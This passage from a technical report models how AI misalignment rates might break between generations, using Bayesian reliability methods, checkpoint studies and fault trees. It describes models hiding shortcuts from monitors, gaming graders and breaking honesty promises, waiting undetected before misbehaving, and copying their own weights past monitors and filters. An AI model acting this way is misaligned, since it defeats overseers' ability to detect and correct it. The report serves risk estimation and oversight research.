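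Littlewood and colleagues object that few analysts can honestly specify a full prior for how the reliabilities of several systems are related. They add that the older systems must be comparable with the new one, which is often hard to show for software. Partial pooling assumes that generation 7 comes from the same population as the other generations, so it allows for ordinary variation but not for a break.

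### Power priors

A power prior discounts old data by raising its likelihood to a power a between 0 and 1. The analyst then multiplies the result by the original prior and the likelihood of the new data. The old trials count in full at a = 1 and are ignored at a = 0. With a = 0.2, the 5,000 trials on the first five generations of the running example carry as much weight as 1,000 trials counted in full.

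Those generations produced 24 misaligned actions and generation 6 produced 12. With the usual exponential prior, the posterior mean for generation 6 is

(24a + 12 + 1)/(5a + 1 + 0.2)

The estimate is about 6.0 per 1,000 with full weight on the evidence from older models, 8.1 with one-fifth weight and 10.8 with no weight. Full weight matches the earlier estimate without a break, and no weight matches the one with a break at generation 6. The Bayes factor between these two extremes is still 3.9, so the data are weak evidence about which weight is right.

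Discounting data from older models does not necessarily make a forecast more cautious. Suppose an analyst wants to forecast the rate for generation 7 before testing it, and applies the weight to all six earlier generations. The forecast is 6.0 with full weight, 5.9 with one-fifth weight and 5.0 with none, because it moves closer to the prior mean of 5 as the old data count for less. The standard deviation rises from 1.0 to 2.0 to 5.0. But an analyst who discounts the old data because the new model might be much worse gets a slightly lower expected rate.

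### The worst prior consistent with a few beliefs

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem by not requiring a full prior. The analyst states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, then uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the most pessimistic answer. Researchers at City, University of London have developed the method for safety-critical software, including cases where a new system replaces an old one.

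The basic measure is the probability of failure on demand, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, such as a reactor shutdown or a car journey. For an AI model, a demand could be a task and a failure could be a misaligned action. One result by Littlewood and colleagues has four premises:

- Each demand fails independently with the same unknown probability, and the tests are representative of real use.
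- The analyst has confidence 1 − α that the old system's failure probability is at most x.
- The analyst has confidence c that the new system's failure probability is no higher than the old system's.
- The new system passes n tests without a failure.

Before any tests, the worst-case probability that the new system fails on its next demand is

1 − (c − α)(1 − x)

provided that c is greater than α. The two beliefs must both hold with probability at least c − α, in which case the new system fails with probability x at worst. In all other cases, the stated beliefs allow it to fail every time. The table uses the paper's example, in which the analyst is 99% confident that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands.

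| Tests passed by the new system | Worst case if c = 90% | Worst case if c = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 per 1,000 | 21 per 1,000 |
| 10 | 5.1 per 1,000 | 1.7 per 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.04 per 1,000 | 1.01 per 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 per 1,000 | 1.00 per 1,000 |

A few clean tests rule out the most extreme possibilities, but the bound never falls below 1 per 1,000, however many tests the new system passes. The analyst said only that the old system's rate was at most 1 per 1,000 and that the new one's was no higher, so the worst prior puts both at exactly that rate. The 1 per 1,000 floor disappears if the analyst can justify some probability that the old system was perfect. If that probability is 50% and c is 90%, the bound after 10,000 clean tests is 0.037 per 1,000.

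Littlewood and colleagues also show that using the old system's failure-rate distribution as the new system's prior is optimistic, even though it assumes no improvement. This holds even if the analyst knows the old distribution and is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of the paper's examples, the worst-case failure probability after 100,000 clean tests is 26 per million, but reusing the old distribution gives about 9 per million. The old distribution puts some probability on very high failure rates, which clean tests quickly rule out. In the worst case, the new system has improved on those rates just enough to make its faults hard to find by testing. A power prior with full weight reuses the old distribution in the same way, even when the analyst is not certain that the new model is no worse.

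### When a good record lowers confidence

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, extend the method to answer a different question, which is how confident the analyst can be that the new system meets a required standard. In their main example, a company has driven an autonomous vehicle in one city and wants to deploy it in another. The same mathematics applies to an old version (A) and a new version (B). The required standard is at most one fatal event in 100 million miles, roughly the record of human drivers in the US. The premises are:

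- Neither version can be better than one fatal event in 10¹⁵ miles.
- The company is 90% confident that each version meets its engineering goal of one fatal event in 10¹⁰ miles.
- It is 95% confident that B is no worse than A.
- Fatal events occur independently from mile to mile, and neither version has had one.

In the worst prior consistent with these beliefs, three possibilities survive A's first clean mile. Both versions meet the goal (with a prior weight of 0.85), A is almost perfect while B just misses the required standard (0.05), or both just miss it (0.05). Let L be the probability of the clean record under each possibility. The guaranteed confidence in B is then

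0.85 × L(both good) / [0.85 × L(both good) + 0.05 × L(only A good) + 0.05 × L(both poor)]

The table shows this calculation for several lengths of A's record. The last column gives how many clean miles B would have to drive to reach 95% confidence.

| Clean miles driven by A | Guaranteed confidence in B before it drives | Clean miles B needs for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 81 million |
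| 75.5 million | 92.0% | 51 million |
| 460 million | 94.1% | 17 million |
| 7.55 billion | 88.9% | 87 million |
| 100 billion | 0.1% | 1 billion |

Without evidence from A, B would need 75.5 million clean miles. A's record can therefore reduce the testing B needs by more than three-quarters, but beyond about 460 million miles, further clean miles from A lower confidence in B. A very long clean record suggests that A is even better than its engineering goal, and the only remaining possibility that fits is that A is almost perfect and B is inadequate.

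Salako and colleagues expect readers to find this possibility absurd, but point out that none of the stated beliefs rules it out. The worst-case prior in effect reproduces the discontinuity hypothesis. The possibility is less absurd for AI models than for cars, because a successor may be able to evade monitors that the older model could not recognise.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the effect by strengthening the belief about improvement. Under their condition, called unconditional improvement, the analyst has the same confidence φ that B is no worse than A whatever A's true failure rate turns out to be. The analyst must also have some confidence that each version meets its engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the required standard r. Their theorem states that as A's clean record grows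 without limit, the guaranteed confidence in B after n clean demands of its own approaches

φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − r)ⁿ]

If B has no record of its own, this is φ. In the vehicle example, an unlimited clean record for A would give 95% confidence in B before B drove a mile, and 97.6% after B drove 75.5 million clean miles. The theorem covers only the limit, so it does not give the guaranteed confidence when A's record is finite. The argument depends heavily on φ, because even an unlimited clean record for the old system cannot make an analyst more confident in an untested new one than in the claim that the new one is no worse.

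### Whether a more capable model is "no worse"

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified confidence that a replacement is no worse than what it replaces. Salako and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on how often similar past changes made matters worse. For AI models, the available records suggest a confidence nearer 50% than 90%, though they are small and cover particular tests. In the red-teaming study by Ford and colleagues, the newer model produced harmful content more often in two of four model families. In the tests of Claude Opus by Lynch and colleagues, the later version misbehaved more often in five of nine comparisons, though most of those differences could be due to chance.

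Doubt about whether a new model is as safe as the old one matters most for rare failures. Suppose an analyst is 99% confident that the old model takes a certain catastrophic action at most once in a million tasks, and the new model completes 1,000 representative tests without taking it. The formula of Littlewood and colleagues gives a worst-case rate for the new model of about 45 per million if the analyst is 90% confident that it is no worse than the old one, and about 290 per million if the analyst is 50% confident. Both figures are far above one per million because 1,000 tests are too few to confirm a rate that low, so doubt about the comparison raises the worst-case rate.

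Unconditional improvement, meaning that the new system is at least as safe as the old one whatever the old one's failure rate, is harder still to justify. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues distinguish it from a general belief that newer development methods produce better systems, because that belief allows for an unusually good old system and an unusually poor new one. Their standard example of unconditional improvement is a system to which engineers add an independent safety monitor. If the monitor can only prevent failures, the new system fails only when the old one would have failed, so it must be at least as safe.

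Training a new AI model may remove some failures and introduce others, and greater capability makes new kinds of failure possible. Anthropic also notes that data poisoning or other sabotage of training could substantially change a model's alignment even if capabilities and training practices stayed the same.

The pattern fits better when a developer keeps the same model and adds a monitor that blocks some of its actions. Even then, the model might respond to a block by trying something worse, in which case the new failures would no longer be a subset of the old ones. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview sometimes takes concerning actions to get around obstacles to finishing a task.

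The conditions of use can change as well as the model. Littlewood and colleagues note that the same theorems apply to an unchanged system in a new environment, provided the analyst has some confidence that the new environment is no more demanding. They give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused an inertial platform from Ariane 4 in the mistaken belief that its new conditions would be no harder. With AI models, both changes tend to happen together. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as more capable than any earlier model and said that people used it more autonomously. For both reasons, an earlier model's clean record in closely supervised work would be a poor guide to how Mythos Preview would behave.

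### A small doubt about a strong claim

The same reasoning applies to any strong safety claim that might be wrong. In a 2025 talk, Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives the example of newly certified airliners. Suppose 90% of new models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, but the other 10% prove much worse, at 10⁻². A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model faces a risk of up to

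0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

The overall risk is about 10,000 times the certified figure of 10⁻⁷, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% of models for which certification was wrong. Halving the proportion of wrong certifications would therefore halve the risk, while improving the certified figure to 10⁻⁹ would barely change it.

An analyst can therefore lower the bound more by limiting how bad things could be if the main claim fails. Strigini calls such a limit a backup claim. If the analyst could be sure that even a wrongly certified airliner had an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁴, the bound would fall to about 10⁻⁵. If the backup claim had a 5% chance of failing, the bound would be about 6 × 10⁻⁵, still a large improvement.

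Anthropic's argument has a similar structure. Its main claim is that severe misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards are the backup. The safeguards are useful as a backup only if they still work when the main claim is false, and strong covert capabilities would undermine both the claim and the safeguards at once.

### How trouble-free operation lowers the bound

Accident-free flights make it less likely that the airliner is one of the bad ones. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) warns against keeping the bad rate at 10⁻² and updating only its probability. A rate that high soon becomes implausible, and the more serious worry is then a lower rate that could easily have caused no accidents so far. The worst-case calculation therefore moves the bad rate to whatever value gives the highest remaining risk. The table applies both methods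 to the airliner.

| Accident-free flights | Risk per million flights, bad rate fixed at 10⁻² | Risk per million flights, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 390 | 390 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 39 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 4 |

After 1,000 flights, the simpler method understates the worst-case risk by a factor of more than 200. The worst case falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of flights, and approaches the certified figure of 0.1 per million only after millions of them. In a similar example from Bishop and colleagues, an analyst who is 80% confident in an accident probability of 10⁻⁵ needs about 1,000 accident-free demands to justify a bound of 10⁻⁴.

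These calculations treat each flight as an independent trial, but consecutive tasks by one AI model may not be independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives conservative bounds for failure-free testing that account for doubt about independence.

### Staged deployment

A developer can use this effect deliberately by starting small and expanding only as the accident-free record grows. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how far each stage can safely extend. The analyst supplies a prior probability that the system has no fault capable of causing an accident. The method combines this with the amount of accident-free operation so far to give a confidence horizon, the amount of further operation that will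 be accident-free with a chosen probability, even under the worst prior distribution consistent with the analyst's probability.

Suppose a developer is 82% sure, before operation begins, that a model has no fault that could cause a catastrophe. If the model then runs without one, the developer can be 95% confident that it will do so for as long again. A prior of 92% extends this horizon to five times the operation so far, so a million tasks without a catastrophe would support 95% confidence about the next five million. A horizon 100 times as long as the operation so far requires a prior of about 95%, which means nearly all the confidence must exist before operation begins.

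The horizon is the time it takes to complete five million more tasks, so it depends on how quickly use grows. With constant use, it is five times the period already elapsed. If vehicles join a fleet at a steady rate from the start, it is only √6 − 1 ≈ 1.45 times that period. In one of the paper's examples, a manufacturer quadruples production after five years, and the horizon drops from 7.2 years to 4.5. Use of an AI model can grow faster than a car fleet. If the total number of completed tasks doubles every month, it reaches six times its current value in log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 months. The horizon would stay at 2.6 months however long the clean record became, unless the developer slowed the growth.

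Anthropic already deploys in stages to some extent. It used Mythos Preview internally before giving access to a small set of outside customers. However, the mathematics of staged deployment assumes that the failure probability stays constant and that past demands are representative of future ones. Bishop and colleagues accept that frequent upgrades violate the first assumption, and suggest showing that each upgrade has not reduced safety. That is difficult to show for AI models. The second assumption is also doubtful, since employees who know they are testing a model may give it different tasks and supervise it more closely than later customers will.

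### Hazards that wait and harm that cannot be undone

Trouble-free operation is reassuring when a dangerous system would probably have caused trouble by now. A model waiting for a better opportunity would not have, so a clean record is as likely from it as from a safe model, just as different regimes can produce identical test results. Both the February and April reports concede that a misaligned model might decide it could not risk getting caught, and so do nothing noticeable for many months after release.

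Suppose an analyst gives a 90% probability that a model is safe, 9% that it has an ordinary fault that would show up at random, and 1% that it is waiting to misbehave. After a long enough clean record, the probability of an ordinary fault is close to zero, but the probability that the model is waiting has risen to about 1.1%, and further clean operation will not lower it. If a waiting model would eventually cause a catastrophe, the long-run risk cannot fall below about 1.1%, even though the worst-case formula for ordinary faults would keep approaching the claimed rate.

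Staged deployment could even create the opportunity that a misaligned model is waiting for, because each expansion gives the model more access and may leave people less time to check each action. Anthropic considers this strategy of waiting very unlikely in models no more capable than Opus 4.6, because it would have expected to see intermediate failures as a warning first. This argument is reasonable for models with weak covert capabilities, but it becomes less reliable as those capabilities improve.

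When harm is irreversible, the first failure may be the catastrophe the developer wanted to prevent. In the airliner example, the chance of at least one accident in the first 100 flights is about 10% × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or 6.3%. Regulators can ground an airliner after its first crash to prevent another, but withdrawing a model from service may no longer help once it has copied itself out of the developer's control.

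Anthropic's August report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, according to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*. For most reversible threats, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them where monitors could see them, and that the company would detect at least one and respond. For irreversible threats, chiefly self-exfiltration and a persistent rogue deployment, the company has to respond before the harm occurs.

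Developers can still learn from a model's operation without waiting for a catastrophe if they count attempts and near misses as failures, as aviation regulators do. A blocked attempt to copy model weights would then end the model's failure-free record, even though the weights never left the company. This approach depends on failed attempts usually coming before a successful one and on monitors being able to recognise them, so it offers little protection against a model capable enough to succeed on its first try.

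## Training changes and checkpoints as evidence of a break

A developer knows what it changed in training and usually saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. It can look to both for evidence of a break without waiting for another model generation.

### Dating a break by a known change

In the running example, the Bayes factor for a break at generation 6 was 3.9 if the analyst had singled out that generation in advance, but only 1.2 if the break could have come at any generation. A training record gives the analyst a legitimate reason to single out a generation. Suppose the developer introduced a new grader (the automated process that scores a model's answers during training) with generation 6, and before seeing any counts, the analyst wrote down that the rate might change there.

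The analyst can also use a prior that allows only a rise in the rate, which makes the Bayes factor 3.9 × 0.986/0.5, or about 7.7. Given a break of unknown direction, 0.986 is the posterior probability that the new rate is higher than the old one, and 0.5 is the prior probability. The table shows how a 10% prior probability of a break updates under each choice.

| What the analyst wrote down before testing | Bayes factor | Probability of a break |
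|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 | 12% |
| Training changed at generations 3 and 6 | 2.2 | 19% |
| Training changed at generation 6 | 3.9 | 30% |
| The change at generation 6 should raise the rate | 7.7 | 46% |
| The change at generation 6 should lower the rate | 0.1 | 1% |

The list of candidate dates has to be short, but keeping it short is hard because almost every model generation brings several changes at once. For the same reason, knowing when a break occurred is not enough to identify its cause.

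It is also not obvious which training changes to list as possible breaks. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). This surprised the researchers, who caution that it may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. An analyst who logged only changes to reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for answers that score well), the stage usually suspected, could have missed the changes that mattered most for those models.

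### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Knowing when training changed doesn't help if the change also altered what testers can see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes such an accident at Google. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them.

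Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of the solutions that indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase applies to the shortcuts themselves, the figures can be put on one scale, starting from 100 shortcuts.

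| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 | +26% |
| Shortcuts taken silently | 11 | 46 | about +310% |
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 | −10% |
| Hacking-related terms (start = 100) | 100 | 39 | −61% |

The 61% is therefore best read as a fall in how much discussion of shortcuts the model produced. The number of shortcuts acknowledged anywhere in its output probably fell much less.

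A series built on either kind of admission would have moved in the wrong direction. Suppose testers run 1,000 tasks on each version, the first version takes 100 shortcuts, and a keyword monitor flags 100 tasks. At the end of training the monitor would flag only 39. Any change-point method would report this fall of more than five standard deviations as a break. Actual shortcuts would have risen to 126, but that is an increase of only 1.7 standard deviations, so the false improvement would be much easier to detect than the real deterioration. An analyst who had predicted in writing that the penalty would reduce shortcuts would have been even more confident in the improvement, because the prediction would appear to have come true.

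The penalty lowered d, the share of misaligned actions that the monitor detects. For a monitor that relies on any admission, d fell from about 89% to 64%. Testers can recover the true counts by dividing each recorded count by d, but only if they can find shortcuts without relying on the model's reasoning, as Google could by examining the solutions themselves.

In a similar Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This comparison makes the penalty a much more convincing cause than its timing alone would. But the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

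Google now avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Gemini 4 Argon*. Mowshowitz suspects that indirect pressure may still be making reasoning harder to monitor. If so, d could drift down without any change a developer would think to record.

### Reward-seeking during one training run

Checkpoints offer many more observations than releases do. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to study reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeker and a well-aligned model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the researchers told the two apart by changing what the model believed.

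The experiment used two copies of one checkpoint. One copy was fine-tuned on thousands of invented documents (news articles, memos, papers) implying that the grader prefers one thing and the developer or users prefer the opposite. The other was fine-tuned on documents with the preferences swapped. The size and direction of any difference in the copies' behavior show whose preference the model follows. The documents had to set two authorities against each other because, in early trials, models told about only one authority's preference tended to infer that the others shared it.

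The researchers measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is not compressed when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. They first checked the method on versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please a known authority, and it identified the correct authority. They then applied the method to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

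In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with about 300 trials in each condition.

| Checkpoint | Told the grader rewards task completion | Told the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. Sampling error is only a few points in each gap, so chance cannot explain the growth, but two checkpoints are too few to show whether the change was abrupt. The researchers' wider measure, averaged over 14 coding evaluations and several checkpoints, also trended upward, more strongly in some evaluations than in others. The gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed flat or changed less. These results are good evidence that the model's dependence on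 the grader increased during the run, but they don't provide evidence that it increased abruptly.

For an analyst of misalignment rates, this method is most useful because it can distinguish regimes that ordinary tests cannot. A late checkpoint would look quite honest on a test if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Counting how often the models discussed their graders would not have helped much either, since the two o3 checkpoints did so in 30% and 32% of transcripts on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking.

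The result may not generalise to other developers. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo's training differed from o3's in many ways, so it does not contradict the o3 result, but it makes it hard to assume that every developer's reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

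### Abrupt changes during fine-tuning

Sudden behavioural changes have appeared mostly in models that researchers deliberately trained on bad data. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it began giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

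Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters and got up to 40% misaligned answers. They found that the behaviour and the weights being trained both changed abruptly during fine-tuning. Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, found that the behaviour changes after the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the training loss changes with the weights. Dating the break by that peak would therefore put it too early.

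During reinforcement learning at Anthropic, a model learned to cheat on its training tasks, and at the same point there was "a sharp increase in all our misalignment evaluations", according to a passage quoted in *When 'Successful' Safety Evaluations Become the Trap*. Developers can watch for when a model learns to cheat, so that point could be used to date a possible break in other behaviours.

A later Anthropic experiment by Qi and colleagues had a different outcome. In August 2026, they trained a version of Claude, nicknamed Hacker Opus, on the worst training environments they could find. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model cheated readily but did no worse than the regular model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. It refused requests such as helping with a terrorist plot unless the researchers both said it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

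Training that rewards cheating can change a model's behavior broadly, or mainly in situations that look graded. An analyst who applied the size of a transition from one of these experiments to another developer's model could be badly wrong about which tests would show the change. Hacker Opus, for example, would have produced a clear break in a series of cheating rates but none in a series of ordinary refusals.

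Researchers have also applied regime models to training runs. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and Saphra (2023) trained the same networks repeatedly with different random seeds, recorded summary statistics such as the mean and variance of the weights, and fitted hidden Markov models to the resulting sequences. The tasks included image classification, masked language modelling (predicting missing words) and grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise after a long period of memorising. The inferred regimes marked phase transitions and "detour" states that slowed learning.

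Twenty training runs with 50 checkpoints each contain 980 transitions, compared with five in the running example's six generations, and the same switch can occur many times. But Hu and colleagues' regimes describe how networks learn. Their approach would apply to misalignment only if tests of the checkpoints showed that misbehaviour differs between regimes.

### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

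Theory can help to explain why a behaviour might appear suddenly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. Suppose a share q of a model's responses show some trait, and one training step multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends on its reward. If that factor averages w₁ for responses with the trait, w₀ for the others and w̄ for all responses, selection changes q by

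q(1 − q)(w₁ − w₀)/w̄

A trait spreads if responses that show it tend to get higher reward, even if the trait doesn't cause the higher reward. In simulations where reward depended only on the quality of an answer, a trait became more common if it tended to accompany good answers and rarer if it tended to accompany bad ones. A trait that never appeared in a response could not spread, however closely it was tied to reward.

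The formula also implies that steady pressure can look like a break, as the steady rise in chess ratings did when measured by games won. Each step multiplies the odds of the trait, q/(1 − q), by w₁/w₀. If this ratio is always 1.1 and the trait starts in one response in 10,000, it appears in just under 1% of responses after 48 steps and about 90% after 120.

| Training step | Share of responses with the trait | Log-odds |
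|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | −9.2 |
| 50 | 1.2% | −4.4 |
| 100 | 58% | 0.3 |
| 150 | 99.4% | 5.1 |

The percentages appear to break between steps 50 and 100, but the log-odds rise in a straight line. Plotting the log-odds is a simple check before calling a transition abrupt, provided the trait is common enough to measure. At step 0, the trait is so rare that a test of 1,000 responses would find no examples about 90% of the time.

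This makes a clean test less reassuring for a model that has more training ahead of it. A trait that appears once in 10,000 responses is hardly different from an absent one at the time, but under steady pressure it could take over within 150 steps. Developers could look for this pressure by measuring whether responses with a worrying trait earn more reward. That works well for traits that are already fairly common, but for a one-in-10,000 trait, they would need tens of thousands of responses to see even a few cases.

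In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a team led by Teun van der Weij introduces trait selection decomposition, a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The team verified it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. A habit that earns reward in only one environment gets less reinforcement as that environment makes up less of the training.

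*Physics of RL* reaches a related conclusion in a toy model, where reward-seeking dominates after training if task variety exceeds a threshold. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the higher the threshold, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. This suggests how gradual change could produce a break between generations. A developer that doubled its number of training environments each generation might see no reward-seeking for several generations and then cross the threshold in a single generation.

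The position of that boundary is unknown for any real model, so the theory does not supply a break probability. It does suggest recording the variety of training tasks, since there is a better reason to let the break probability depend on that than on general capability. The model's state before reinforcement learning is also worth recording. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which reinforcement learning amplifies tendencies a model already had. A break that appears during reinforcement learning may therefore originate in an earlier stage.

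### From checkpoints to generations

Suppose the developer in the running example kept ten checkpoints of generation 6 and ran 1,000 trials on each, and that the first six checkpoints averaged 5 misaligned actions and the last four averaged 12. The Bayes factor for a break at the seventh checkpoint would be about 220. Averaged over all nine possible break positions, it would still be at least 24, far above the Bayes factor of 1.2 from the six generations. The developer would have strong evidence that the model got worse during training and a good idea of when it happened.

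It would have learned much less about generation 7, partly because neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all their training. If the correlation between neighbours is ρ and falls geometrically with distance, N checkpoints give roughly as much information about a long-run average as N(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.95, 100 checkpoints give less information than three independent ones. The correlation in real runs may well be high. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports that training changed the weights of 13 models so regularly that the researchers could extrapolate the final update from early checkpoints.

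A single run may also be unrepresentative. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained the same 2-billion-parameter model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order. The resulting models differed greatly. Some claimed to have feelings, one kind professed loyalty to the Party, and another awarded itself top marks. The model set its own rewards, which probably magnified small random differences, so ordinary training should vary less. But the 60 results show why hundreds of checkpoints from one run cannot establish what another run would do. Extra checkpoints reduce the noise within a run but not the variation between runs, just as extra trials did not reduce τ.

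A break within a training run need not be a break between generations. If every generation learned to cheat halfway through reinforcement learning and later safety training removed the habit, each run would contain two sharp transitions, but the released models would all behave alike. Højmark and colleagues mention that early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check, which may be an example of the first transition. Only the final checkpoint of each run belongs in the series of generations. The o3 checkpoints are a poor guide to released models because they had no safety training.

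Checkpoints are most useful for finding causes, because a developer can go back to one and train again. In the example, the developer could return to the sixth checkpoint of generation 6 and continue training eight times with different random seeds, four with the new grader and four with the old one. If all four runs with the new grader had higher rates than the other four, the probability of that happening by chance alone would be 1 in 70. The forecast for generation 7 would then depend on whether the developer used the new grader. A sensible starting point would be 10.8 per 1,000 with it, as estimated from generation 6, or 4.8 without it, as estimated from the first five generations. Eight partial runs of a frontier model would be very expensive, so most developers would probably try this on a smaller model first and would then have to show that the grader affects the larger one in the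 same way.

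## Scenario-weighted fault trees

The earlier sections mostly allowed for a break in one rate at a time. Estimating the overall risk means combining several rates, such as how often a model attempts something harmful and how often each safeguard fails, and a break could change many of them at once. Engineers combine such probabilities in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the failures that could cause it.

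*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces the large-scale use of fault trees to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. The method works best when analysts can list in advance the ways a system can fail, which is much easier for a reactor than for an AI model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) points out that nobody can split a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can split a reactor into pumps and valves. A tree of the safeguards around a model partly avoids this problem because testers can measure how often a monitor or a network filter fails, although those measurements come from existing models.

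### Gates and minimal cut sets

The unwanted outcome at the top of the tree is the top event, and the failures at the bottom are basic events. Logic gates connect them. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, and the event above an OR gate occurs if at least one does. If the events below a gate are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate, the analyst multiplies their probabilities of not occurring and subtracts the result from 1.

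Suppose the top event is that an AI agent copies its own weights to an outside server during a year of internal use. The tree has four basic events, with invented probabilities.

| Basic event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A: the agent attempts to copy its weights | 0.01 |
| M: the monitor misses the attempt | 0.01 |
| F: the network filter lets the data out | 0.01 |
| R: a misconfigured route bypasses both safeguards | 0.001 |

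The agent succeeds if it makes an attempt and either both safeguards fail or the misconfigured route exists. In symbols, the top event is A AND ((M AND F) OR R), and its probability is

0.01 × [1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.01) × (1 − 0.001)] ≈ 0.000011

or about 1 in 91,000.

A cut set is any combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one of its events would leave a combination that is no longer enough. This tree has two minimal cut sets, {A, M, F} and {A, R}. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that analysts can use minimal cut sets to decide which failures to quantify and fix first. In this tree, {A, M, F} has a probability of one in a million and {A, R} has a probability of ten in a million, so the developer should look for misconfigured routes before improving the monitor.

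### Solving the tree once per scenario

That advice assumes continuity. Suppose the next model might be able to recognise what both safeguards look for. Each safeguard fails with probability 0.01 under continuity and 0.5 after such a break, and the break has a weight of 0.1. The analyst solves the tree once for each scenario and then takes the weighted average of the answers. Given an attempt, and leaving the misconfigured route aside, the probability that both safeguards fail is

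0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² ≈ 0.025

Solving the tree in each scenario and then averaging the results gives 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or about 0.025. Averaging each safeguard's failure probability first requires solving the tree only once, but it gives an answer seven times too low. The average for each safeguard, 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, is correct, but 0.059² is only about 0.0035.

The error comes from treating the break as a separate event for each safeguard. Squaring 0.059 gives a weight of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, to the case in which the break affects both safeguards. It gives 18% to cases in which one safeguard faces the new model and the other still faces the old one, which cannot happen. In general, if a safeguard fails with probability a under continuity and b after a break of weight w, averaging first loses

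w(1 − w)(b − a)²

which is 0.0216 here. The loss grows quickly with the number of safeguards.

| Safeguards that must all fail | Solve per scenario, then average | Average first, then solve | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.0035 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.0125 | 0.0002 | 61 |

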